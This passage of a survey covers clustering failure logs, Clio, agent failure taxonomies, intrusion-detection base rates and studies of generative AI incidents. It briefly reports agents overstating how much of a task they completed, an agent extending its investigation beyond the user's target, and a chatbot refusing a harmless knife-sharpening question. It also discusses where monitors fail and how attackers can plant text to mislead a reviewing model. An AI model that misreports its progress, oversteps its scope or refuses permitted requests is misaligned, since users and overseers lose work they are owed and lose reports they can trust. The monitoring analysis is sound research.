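N is the number of logs and n is the number that contain the event. The function S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, the whole term simplifies to N / (N + n). The contrast term c(e) is 1 if the event occurs only in production, and 0 if it also occurs in the laboratory.

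Suppose there are 100 logs. An event that appears in all of them and in the laboratory has a weight of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An event that appears in five logs and never in the laboratory has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 100/105, or about 0.98.

LogCluster compares logs by cosine distance, which is 0 if two logs contain the same events in the same proportions and 1 if they have no events in common. Suppose two logs share three routine events, and each also has one rare production event that the other lacks. Without weights, the distance between them is 0.25, since three of each log's four events match. With the weights above, it is 0.84. LogCluster stops merging groups at a distance of 0.5, so the weights keep these two logs in separate groups, and an engineer sees two problems rather than one.

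LogCluster represents each group by the log with the smallest average distance to the others. It then checks a knowledge base of earlier sequences, so engineers read only representative logs they have not seen before. Lin and colleagues tested the method on two Hadoop-based applications and two large Microsoft services and found that it outperformed an earlier method. Microsoft later used it in many of its services.

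However, their accuracy measure favours methods that produce many small groups, which can match the true causes by chance. Rosenberg and Moonen point this out and use a corrected measure. They also score the two properties of a signature separately: homogeneity, the extent to which each group contains only one cause, and completeness, the extent to which each cause stays in one group. A method can achieve perfect homogeneity by putting every log in its own group, or perfect completeness by putting all of them together, so neither score means much alone.

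Rosenberg and Moonen applied LogCluster to failed software tests at Cisco, where engineers had already written search patterns that identified the cause of each failure. One of the 18 datasets had 342 failed runs with 30 known causes. With perfect grouping, an engineer would read 30 logs instead of 342, or 91% fewer. In a companion study, *Improving Problem Identification via Automated Log Clustering using Dimensionality Reduction* (2018), they concluded that the method was workable on this kind of log but that its results depended on the settings. Compressing correlated events into fewer dimensions made it more accurate and less sensitive to those settings. The lower sensitivity helps operators with unlabelled failures, who have no known causes to tune the threshold against.

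Engineers also have to decide which groups deserve attention. In *Identifying Impactful Service System Problems via Log Analysis*, He and Lin (2018) note that most logs record normal operation, and they prioritise problems that worsen a service's key performance indicators. For the kitchenware shop, one such indicator might be the share of chats the assistant hands over to staff.

### Recognising a crisis from its metrics

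Metrics can provide a signature even without log messages. Slow response times show that a data centre is in trouble, but they can have many causes, each of which may need a different fix. In *Fingerprinting the datacenter*, Bodík, Goldszmidt and colleagues tried to recognise whether a crisis had happened before, so that operators could reuse the earlier fix.

Their method selects the relevant metrics from the hundreds a data centre collects and summarises them as a fingerprint, using quantiles across the machines. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the machines fall. For example, if 6 machines out of 100 develop very long queues, the median queue hardly changes but the 95th percentile jumps. If queues grow on every machine, both rise. These two crises therefore have different fingerprints, even if customers experience the same delay.

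Bodík and colleagues evaluated this method with four months of trouble tickets from a working data centre with hundreds of machines. It gave operators the information they needed to start the right recovery with 80% correctness in an average of 10 minutes, 50 minutes before the operators' deadline.

A language-model service runs on similar machines, so fingerprints should help with its overloads and hardware faults. They would not help when the model states the wrong returns policy, because that error changes none of these metrics.

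### Five complaints and one refusal

Suppose that the shop's assistant gives customers with faulty goods the wrong deadline because of one outdated line in its instructions. Five of these customers write to the shop:

1. "Your bot refused my refund for a dead kettle."
2. "The chatbot is useless. Get me a person."
3. "Why do you advertise 60 days' cover if it isn't true?"
4. "I paid for a repair you should have covered."
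5. "Please cancel my loyalty card."

All five complaints have the same cause, but the only words any two of them share are "a", "for", "my" and "you". A method that weights words as LogCluster weights events would probably put each complaint in its own group. Embeddings would do somewhat better, since the first and fourth complaints are both about the cost of broken goods. But the second and fifth don't mention returns, so no measure of text similarity can recover their cause.

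The conversations behind the complaints are more informative. If the shop can link each complaint to a stored conversation, it can group the cases by what the assistant said, and all five would fall in the group that mentions the 30-day deadline. That group would also include customers who had changed their minds about a working kettle, for whom 30 days is correct. Someone would still have to read examples from the group to notice that it mixes right and wrong answers.

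Suppose two other customers receive the reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." One had asked how to sharpen a carving knife, and the model mistook this for a question about weapons. The other had asked where her order was, but the order tool timed out and the assistant gave up. Any method that groups replies by their text would put these two together, much as Microsoft's system once grouped all of a program's freezes. Repairing the order tool would shrink the group without helping anyone who asks about knives.

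Ordinary telemetry can separate these two refusals, because only the second has a tool call that ended in an error. It would not separate a refusal caused by the model's training from one caused by an overly strict sentence in the shop's instructions, because the reply, the status code and the sequence of steps could all be identical. To find the cause, an engineer would have to remove the sentence and ask the question again, preferably several times.

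Varied wording is a problem in ordinary software too. *LLM4Log* notes that one failure may be worded differently across a system's components and versions. But developers wrote all of those variants, and their number is usually finite.

### Clio: grouping conversations by meaning

*Clio* (2024) presents a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations with its Claude models without staff having to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the system's privacy, also describes how it works. In outline:

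1. A language model extracts an attribute, or "facet", from each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal information.
2. Clio turns each extracted description into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm groups descriptions with similar embeddings.
4. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations. A language model summarises what each remaining group has in common.
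5. Another model call checks each summary for personal information and grades it from 1, for summaries that contain direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for those with only general details.

Clio also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that staff can move from a broad topic to a narrower one.

Because the model describes every conversation in similar terms, differences in wording matter much less than they do in LogCluster. The meaning of the groups then depends on the facet. If the shop extracted what each customer wanted, the kettle conversation would join hundreds of others about returns. If it extracted the deadline the assistant gave and whether the goods were faulty, the wrong answers would form their own group. However, someone would already have to suspect that deadlines were a problem to choose that facet.

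Grouping can also expose misuse that looks harmless one conversation at a time. Suppose 300 accounts each ask an assistant for one positive kettle review, each in the voice of a different customer. Each request looks like ordinary writing help, so a detector that scores conversations separately would be unlikely to flag it. Together, the requests look like a campaign of fake reviews. The size of the group suggests that one person is behind it, but proving that would take evidence linking the accounts. The number of accounts matters as well as the number of conversations, because one source can produce many records. A single computer with malware once sent Microsoft 27,000 error reports.

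The privacy threshold can hide small problems. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a week and the assistant misstates the policy in 3% of them, it gives 30 wrong answers a week. Even if these formed a perfect group, a minimum group size of 50 would remove it. Two weeks' data would contain 60, enough to keep the group, but by then twice as many customers would have received the wrong answer. With a lower threshold, the shop would find the fault sooner, but users would have less protection. That loss of protection matters because *CLIOPATRA* shows that an attacker can extract private information even with Clio's protections in place.

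### Taxonomies and clusters of failed agent runs

The log of an agent's run has more information to group by than a chat log does, including the tools the agent called, the results and the point at which it stopped without finishing. Researchers have sorted failed runs by fixed lists of failure types and by clustering.

The best-known list of failure types is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Its 14 types fall into three categories: poor specification or design of the system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these categories account for 42%, 37% and 21% of failures respectively, based on more than 200 traces. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the MAST dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces, so the percentages may come from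 only part of it.

A fixed list of failure types lets researchers compare systems, but it can miss failures outside the settings that produced it. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, sorted 881 runs into the MAST types and then allowed up to two new types per run. The new types included overstating how much of the task was complete (122 cases) and recovering ineffectively from errors (160 cases). *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private information. Its list has no counterpart for three MAST types, including repeated steps, and includes some types that MAST lacks, such as never discovering what another agent can do.

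*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failed run to have several labels because several causes may interact. This abandons the ideal of one bug per bucket, probably rightly. An agent might misread a request, call the wrong tool and then fail to check the answer, and fixing any one of these mistakes might have prevented the failure.

Clustering lets the categories come from the failures themselves. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, a language model finds and describes the earliest clear mistake in each failed run. People then review clusters of these descriptions and decide on a set of categories, and a model assigns each mistake to one of them. Starting from the earliest mistake helps because an early mistake can cause many later ones, which would otherwise look like separate faults.

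Even these descriptions can word the same thing differently. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), a language model merges equivalent actions by the same agent before the method compares runs. Descriptions of failures also all sound somewhat alike, so *ProbeAgent* (2026) reduces the part that their embeddings have in common. To test both properties of a signature directly, it has a model describe each group and accepts the description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. Otherwise the group stays unresolved. This is a stricter standard than a plausible summary, but the judge is still a language model.

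*Taxi* (2026) offers some of the most practical evidence, with five production cases in which clustering the steps of agent runs exposed a fault that success and failure labels had not revealed. In one case, a search tool mishandled regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and returned "no matches found" for searches that should have succeeded. In another, agents kept calling a tool that wasn't installed, then abandoned that line of work. In a third, an agent extended its investigation beyond the target the user had set.

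The broken search tool shows that clustering can find a common fault that anomaly detection would miss because the fault has become part of the baseline. "No matches found" is a normal result, and if the tool had always been broken, the frequency of that message would have been normal too, so DeepLog would have learned to predict it. Clustering can still group these failures because it needs no prior definition of bad behaviour and no healthy period for comparison. Grouping was easier here because software wrote the tool's replies, so thousands of failed searches had nearly the same text. In this respect, tool results are more like Hadoop logs than conversations.

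But a person still has to work out what a cluster means. Someone had to inspect the failed searches to discover that the text was there and the tool had missed it. Fixed rules avoid some of this work. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applied named rules to 2,500 runs of coding agents and found that search loops, in which an agent keeps looking for the same evidence, were the most stable sign of difficulty. These rules give the same result each time, and each result can be traced to the steps that triggered it. However, they can find only patterns that someone has already named, and Shu and colleagues do not treat them as proof of why a particular run failed.

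Rare failures are harder to cluster. *ProbeAgent* leaves some failures unassigned, and Clio deliberately discards small groups. Microsoft could reasonably assume that a real bug would recur and that its reports would eventually accumulate in a bucket. But a chatbot may give one customer dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products and never repeat it in a recognisable form. Collecting more conversations might not turn that case into a group, so the operator would have to find it by examining the conversation itself.

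## Network intrusion detection: anomaly detection in open-ended traffic

A break-in, like a single piece of dangerous advice, may never recur in a similar form, so security researchers have tried since the 1980s to recognise attacks individually. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes two main strategies. Signature detection looks for behaviour already identified as an attack. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect, so it could in principle catch a new kind of attack. Network traffic is much less predictable than Hadoop's logs, which makes this research a better guide to monitoring chatbots.

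### Denning's model of normal use

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed that exploiting a system's weaknesses requires using it abnormally, so a program could detect attacks by looking for abnormal use. Her model uses audit records of who did what to which file or program to build a statistical profile of each user, which might cover how often and when they log in and how many files they open.

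One of Denning's tests flags a value that lies more than d standard deviations from the mean of earlier values. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of values lie that far out, whatever the distribution. With d = 4, the limit is 6.25%, and if an accountant opens an average of 40 files a day with a standard deviation of 10, the test flags any day on which she opens more than 80. Another of Denning's tests uses the probability that one type of event follows another, an idea that DeepLog later developed with a neural network.

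The system raises a false alarm if the accountant opens 100 files at the end of the tax year, but none if a thief steals her password and opens 30. The test measures only whether behaviour is unusual compared with past data. Whether it is malicious depends on who is acting, what they intend and what they have permission to do, and audit records contain little of this information. Unusual behaviour is still useful evidence when an attack can't avoid producing it, as when someone guessing passwords causes hundreds of failed logins. But harmless users also do unusual things, and they far outnumber attackers.

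Axelsson notes that attackers might also teach a self-learning system to accept what they do. For example, the thief could open slightly more files each day until 100 files a day looked normal.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, but few operators used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that this was because intrusion detection is harder than the tasks where machine learning had succeeded, such as spam filtering and product recommendation. They did not claim that machine learning could never detect intrusions.

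*Outside the Closed World* argues that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to known examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, then decides which a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and must treat everything else as hostile, which is correct only if its training data cover all normal traffic. The assumption that they do is the closed-world assumption of the paper's title, and it is broader than *MoniLog*'s, which concerned only the list of log events.

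Examples of known attacks may not help with new ones. Axelsson discusses an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which signature detectors found a much smaller share of the attacks that were new to them than of known ones. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that some more recent detectors learn from unlabelled traffic and can catch attacks absent from their training data. Operators therefore have good reason to use known examples where they exist, but those examples don't replace anomaly detection for finding new attacks.

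Errors in intrusion detection do more harm than a bad book recommendation, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be ruinous. Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter in practice. According to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues argued that false alarms had no significant effect on the security teams it examined. In contrast, security analysts in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reported large numbers of false alarms. They attributed most of these to "benign triggers", which are real events that have a legitimate explanation.

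An analyst cannot tell from an anomaly score what happened or whether the organisation's rules forbid it. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap. A file-sharing program may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a bank, so no general detector can determine whether its use is a violation. Software can now list the measurements that contributed most to a score, which helps a little. Analysts may also be able to judge alarms correctly without a full explanation. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, researchers showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees made the correct decision in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification.

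Sommer and Paxson also point out that traffic varies enormously, even within one network. Data volume, connection length and the mix of applications can change within hours. Averaging over longer periods gives steadier numbers but can hide short attacks. El Mahdaouy and colleagues review another remedy, analysing related connections together. For example, malware may contact its controller at regular intervals, a pattern that looks unusual even when each contact seems ordinary. They conclude that context can improve detection when attacks leave such patterns, but that the size of the gain depends heavily on how rigorously researchers test it.

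Rigorous tests are difficult because organisations rarely share traffic that contains private data, and nobody knows for certain which connections in a real recording are attacks. The DARPA evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson could not check that data because US export restrictions kept him from getting it. Better practices, such as training only on data older than the test data, would solve part of the problem, but they can't supply missing labels or make a simulated network realistic.

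Sommer and Paxson advise researchers to narrow the task. Before choosing an algorithm, researchers should specify the threat: what kind of network they want to protect, how much damage a missed attack would do, and how skilled and determined the attackers are. They should then look for a particular kind of attack and be able to explain why the detector can distinguish it from normal traffic.

The results Axelsson collected fit this advice. Two detectors based on general statistics of behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than he thought tolerable. Another detector came close to his target by learning the order in which certain Unix programs make requests to the operating system. Those programs follow fixed code, much as Hadoop does. But a narrow scope requires someone to think of the threat in advance, which gives up part of the appeal of anomaly detection.

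### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson's target for false alarms follows from the arithmetic of rare events. Suppose a chatbot service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are abusive. A detector with a recall of 90% finds 90 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal sessions. Its precision is 90 / (90 + 9,999), or 0.9%. If analysts spent two minutes on each alert, they would need 336 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts, to review one day's alerts.

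If p is the share of sessions that are abusive, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so half the alerts are real only if f is about r × p. Here that is 0.9 × 0.0001, or 0.009%.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
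| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that found all 100 abusive sessions but still had a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 1%.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, and ignoring it is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000, the same rate as abuse in the example above. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

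Axelsson imagines a small office that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector had a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would be real. That may still be too few, because studies of power stations and factories suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. However, Axelsson found no such experiments with security staff, and he assumed the number of intrusions.

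The calculation also depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson concedes that someone using a stolen identity might leave traces in many more records than his scenario assumes. Suppose the 100 abusive chatbot sessions come from 10 accounts with 10 sessions each, normal accounts have five each, and the operator investigates only accounts with at least three flagged sessions. If the detector's errors were independent, this rule would flag practically all 10 abusive accounts and only about two of the 199,980 normal ones.

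But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A novelist who writes about poisoners might set off the detector in every session, so the rule would probably produce many more than two false alarms. Abusers could also evade the rule by using each account only once.

### What later reviews found

Later reviews suggest that many researchers did not heed these warnings. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. At least to some extent, 90% used data that did not represent the real problem, and 73% let the model learn from information it would not have in practice. Some log studies made the second mistake by shuffling logs before splitting them. The reviewers judged the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of the papers and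 partly present in others, and 77% of the authors who answered their survey said it was frequent in security research.

Arp and colleagues also retested Kitsune, a detector made of 13 small neural networks that calculates 115 measurements for each packet. The test used a recorded simulation of the Mirai malware spreading through a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine other connected devices. They compared Kitsune with a simple rule that counts packets in ten-second windows and flags unusually high or low counts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%.

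The counting rule did so well because the simulated attack was conspicuous. All normal activity seemed to stop when it began. Arp and colleagues argue that this dataset gave no reason to prefer the complicated method, and that finding this out required trying a simple one. They don't suggest that counting packets would find Mirai on a real network, or that Kitsune cannot find other attacks.

More recent work has found similar problems. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that detectors' scores fall substantially when researchers preserve the order of events, test on a different dataset or use realistic base rates, and that two of the most widely used datasets contain labelling errors. A shortage of data is not the main obstacle, since *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) compares 89 datasets. It also reports that only a fraction of network security teams relied on machine learning in the early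 2020s. In *SoK* (2023), a review of how useful these methods are in practice, Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider attribute practitioners' scepticism to the limited scope of research papers. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani report in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) that Snort and Suricata, two open-source intrusion detectors, still rely mainly on signatures by default.

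### Which premises hold for language-model traffic

Variety is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a network. Network protocols specify what a valid message looks like, whereas chatbot users can type anything. Testing is probably harder too, because deciding whether a conversation breaks a rule often takes judgement, reviewers may disagree, and the operator may later change the rule. An operator could write abusive conversations for a test, but these might be as easy to spot as the simulated Mirai attack.

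The preference for known examples applies to language-model services almost unchanged. An operator with a thousand confirmed cases of one kind of fraud should train a classifier on them rather than rely on an anomaly detector to find the next one. The base-rate arithmetic is also the same, although the base rate will vary between services and kinds of abuse.

The semantic gap is narrower for language-model services than for network monitoring. Encryption increasingly hides the contents of traffic from network monitors, which have to work from records of who contacted whom and how much data they sent. A chatbot's operator has the conversation in plain text if it keeps a content log. A language model can read a flagged session and explain in ordinary words what seems wrong. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe similar uses in security operations centres, where models explain alerts and help analysts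 sort them.

This also means false alarms take up less staff time, because a model can dismiss many of them before they reach a person. They can still harm customers if the operator responds by suspending an innocent customer's account or letting staff read private conversations.

Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, tested three fairly small language models on 75 scenarios of login behaviour. The best, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, classified 89.3% correctly, compared with 49.3% for a statistical anomaly detector. It detected 80% of 20 borderline anomalies, while the statistical detector found 15%. This suggests that a model can use context that statistics of past behaviour miss, though logins are much simpler than conversations. Another of the models often gave answers in an unusable format.

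Two-thirds of the scenarios in this test were anomalous, a much higher base rate than in a real service. The results imply that Llama wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal scenarios, or about 8%. At the same error rates, it would raise more than 83,000 false alarms a day if it read all 1,000,000 sessions in the earlier example, and only about one alert in a thousand would be real.

An operator can instead have the model read only the sessions that a cheaper detector has flagged. Google's 2026 anomaly detector for business agents works this way. With the same error rates, Llama would reduce the 10,089 alerts to about 912, of which 79 would be real, raising precision from 0.9% to about 9%. If a stronger model had the same recall but a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision would reach 44%.

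These figures may be optimistic, because the normal sessions that the first detector flags are likely to be unusual ones that are also hard for a model to classify. The model never reads the 10 abusive sessions that the first detector missed. Attackers can also include text meant to mislead any model that reads the session. A model that reads only the session may lack information about who sent the request or what they have permission to do.

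## Microsoft's record of generative AI incidents, 2020 to 2024

Microsoft keeps incident records for its generative AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which other companies use GPT models. Unlike most tests of detectors, such records can show who noticed each fault first. Chen and colleagues studied them and found that people, rather than monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. One possible reason is that the services and their monitors were new. Another is that some faults can be recognised only when someone reads the output.

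### Two sets of incidents

Microsoft's engineers keep a ticket for each incident, recording its severity, their discussion, the cause and the remedy. Chen and colleagues collected closed tickets from June 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3, to February 2024. They included tickets that belonged to a generative AI service or had a word such as "OpenAI", "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. This gave them hundreds of thousands of incidents, and they collected the same number from Microsoft's other services for comparison. The company withheld the exact counts. Generative AI incidents became almost ten times as frequent after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as they had been in the GPT-3.5 period, so most of these tickets probably come from the final year of the study period.

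To study symptoms, causes and remedies, the researchers chose a much smaller set of high-severity incidents that had a detailed analysis of the cause, leaving out false alarms. Two of them labelled the incidents by hand, using 40% to develop the categories, 20% to check them and 40% to measure their agreement. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for symptoms, 0.93 for causes and 0.89 for remedies. These scores may slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers labelled in several rounds and kept the most consistent one. They also recorded only the main symptom of each incident, even if it had several.

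### Who reported the incidents

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among all reports (calculated from the rows above) | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
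| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The study's table shows that 11.0% of the incidents monitors reported in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services, though the introduction presents these figures as overall false-alarm rates. They are shares of reports rather than of normal cases, so subtracting them from 100% gives the monitors' precision, which was 89.0% for generative AI and 96.2% for other services. Excluding false alarms barely changes the share of incidents that people reported, which becomes 39.4% for generative AI and 13.6% for other services.

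"People" here includes Microsoft's engineers as well as customers, so the study does not show how many faults reached customers first. The figures also cannot be used to calculate the monitors' recall, because unreported faults have no tickets.

Chen and colleagues take the low number of distinct monitors as a sign that generative AI services needed more varied ones. Each monitor that raised any incidents for these services raised about four on average, compared with 1.3 for other services. However, the comparison incidents could come from any of Microsoft's other services, which probably have far more monitors in total. A fault that repeatedly sets off the same monitor would also increase the number of incidents per monitor.

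Engineers took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate generative AI incidents as other incidents (elsewhere the study gives 1.83 times, without explaining the difference). Mitigation took longer for every type of remedy. Human-reported incidents took longer to mitigate than monitor-reported ones, partly because a monitor's ticket names the failing service and often links to a troubleshooting guide. Engineers had to transfer 14.3% of human-reported incidents to another team, compared with about 9% of monitor-reported ones.

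### What a failed-call monitor can detect

The study's sample monitor has a 4% threshold for failed calls over 60 minutes. Suppose a service makes 10,000 calls an hour to other services at a steady rate. In a complete outage, the monitor would pass its threshold of 400 failures after about two and a half minutes. But if 3% of calls failed all day, it would never fire, despite 7,200 failures. A lower threshold would catch this fault but raise more false alarms.

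The monitor's incident report lists 82 failures under five messages. The cause was an expired secret key, which the application needed to prove its identity. Chen and colleagues say the list made this clear immediately, though only six of the failures carried the message about the key. An engineer who looked only at the largest group would have missed the cause.

The high-severity incidents had three kinds of main symptom. Judging by its rule, the sample monitor would detect some of them much better than others:

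| Main symptom | Share | What the monitor could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | 49.8% | calls that fail or time out | calls that are slow but succeed |
| Deployment failure | 35.7% | failed calls to a missing model or resource | a customer's model that is not ready on time, if nothing calls it yet |
| Invalid inference | 14.5% | bad output that makes another program's call fail | any other bad output |

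Invalid inference means the model runs without an error but returns something wrong. It includes poor or irrelevant answers (10.7% of incidents) and faults in the filters meant to block harmful content (3.8%). This monitor would count a call as successful even if the filter let harmful text through. It might detect a filter that blocks harmless prompts, but only if the service records each block as a failed call.

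Some bad output has ordinary causes. In one incident, faulty graphics processors handled requests incorrectly and the model returned gibberish. In another, the code ignored an error during deployment, so an invalid model kept serving requests. Ordinary telemetry, such as hardware checks or the deployment error, might have revealed both faults earlier, even though the replies counted as successes.

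The records also include misuse by a malicious user who got around the limit on the number of items in a single request. Engineers blocked the user and made the service check the size in each request. Recognising this abuse did not require reading any text, because it involved a number in the request.

### New services or unreadable faults?

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the high share of incidents that people reported. They found that 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that many monitors had been adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. They also say that users often identify and report invalid inference, but they don't say how often.

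Some of the evidence supports the explanation that the services were new. Faults that only a reader can recognise would explain why monitors missed incidents, but not why 11.0% of the monitors' reports were false or why every type of remedy took longer. However, 45.9% is a share of services, not of incidents, so a few finished services with many customers could have produced most of the tickets.

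A rough calculation shows how much the unreadable faults could explain. Suppose that invalid inference made up 14.5% of all incidents, as it did of the severe ones, and that people reported every case. Suppose also that monitors caught everything else as well as they do in other services. People would then have reported

14.5% + 85.5% × 13.7% = 26.2%

of all incidents. That covers about half the gap between 13.7% and 38.3%. To cover all of it, invalid inference would have to make up about 28.5% of incidents. This is possible, because a few bad answers would rarely count as a severe incident, so such faults may be more common among the less severe tickets.

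The published data cannot settle this, because the detection figures come from the large set of incidents and the symptoms from the small one. It would help to know what share of the incidents with each symptom people reported, and whether that share was lower for finished services than for previews, but the study gives neither.

### Evidence from later studies

A later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), suggests that new monitoring systems miss many faults even when the faults produce errors. It analysed 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs language models and some other models. Every incident had an HTTP error code, which in 115 cases was 500, the general code for a server failure. Yet monitors raised the alarm before customers did in only about 74% of incidents. This figure does not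 show that monitoring had improved since the earlier study, because that study covered incidents of all severities.

Ranganathan and colleagues blame some delays on permissive thresholds and on endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) with little traffic. A fixed percentage threshold works badly for these low-traffic endpoints. If an endpoint receives 20 requests an hour, a single failure is 5% and would set off a 4% alarm. The researchers recommend anomaly detection and thresholds that adapt to each endpoint.

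Only about five of the 156 incidents involved invalid output, and even these had error codes. In one case, a model produced malformed speech output, which caused errors in the programs that parsed it. Ordinary monitors can therefore detect bad output if another program depends on its format, but a well-formed wrong answer read by a customer causes no such errors.

Reports from people who run open models themselves suggest that wrong output becomes relatively more important as software matures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures that users reported for the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. Crashes accounted for 61.1% and incorrect functionality, which includes bad output, for 33.9%. These shares may not apply to hosted services, whose operators handle the installation and memory problems that cause many of the crashes.

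Public status pages cannot show how often hosted services produce wrong output. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, examined the pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024 and found that only 6.15% of incident reports included a postmortem. They calculated that ChatGPT was fully available on 88.85% of days. But this measure is based on minutes of outage, so a day of poor answers would count as fully available unless OpenAI had declared an outage.

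Users can be among the first to report a failure, even a conspicuous one. During a major ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, complaints on the website DownDetector rose at around 17:30, and OpenAI's status page dated the start of its investigation to 17:56. OpenAI identified the problem at 20:39 and resolved it within 17 minutes. Its engineers may have known about the fault before they updated the page, so the 26-minute difference does not reliably measure the delay in OpenAI's monitoring.

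More recent status reports are no more informative about causes. In *AIDA*, Wenbin Wu (2026) compiled 3,085 incidents at 17 model developers from January 2025 to October 2026 and found that 95% of the developers' status reports gave no root cause. Among disruptions of one to 24 hours with a stated cause, the most common causes were failures at an outside cloud provider (27%), changes to software or settings (20%) and overload (19%). These figures classify incidents by cause, not symptom, so they don't show how many involved bad answers.

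### Which bad outputs need a reader

Simple programs could recognise some bad output. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined 102 bugs that made software that runs models produce unexpected text. The text contained garbled characters in 37 cases, was far too long or too short in 15, and repeated itself excessively in 13. Checks on characters, length and repetition could probably flag most of these 65 cases, and token counts alone might reveal the abnormal lengths. Such checks would be less useful for the remaining 37 bugs, which produced meaningless text or answers that varied when they should have been identical.

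Faults are harder to detect when the output looks valid. *Ekka* (2026) studied 70 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked acceptable but scored worse on standard tests. One answer might not reveal such a fault, because a healthy model also makes mistakes. An operator would have to compare many answers with a known standard or with the model's earlier results.

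*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, in which every automated check passed. The user caught about 70% of them by looking at the system's output, after delays of 13 hours to 60 days. In one case, a bug saved an error page where the model's news input should have been, and the model wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The 70% figure is weak evidence about services in general, because Wu selected incidents that the checks had missed and had no independent labellers.

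A program that read the same output would not necessarily have caught these faults either. In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the collection had grown to 24 incidents. Only three were clearly within reach of a monitor that reads outputs, and another five were partly within reach. Catching some of the rest may have required better use of ordinary logs. In one of the original incidents, a component could not find a file and ran without its filter for five days. It had logged the change, but nobody read the log line.

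## Two declines in Claude's quality, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers in August and September 2025. In March and April 2026, the same happened to users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of the faulty replies looked like ordinary ones, and in both periods users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. It then published accounts of both declines, which describe six separate faults, all in the software and settings around the models. These faults still count as behavioural drift, although none came from retraining a model.

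### Three faults in August and September 2025

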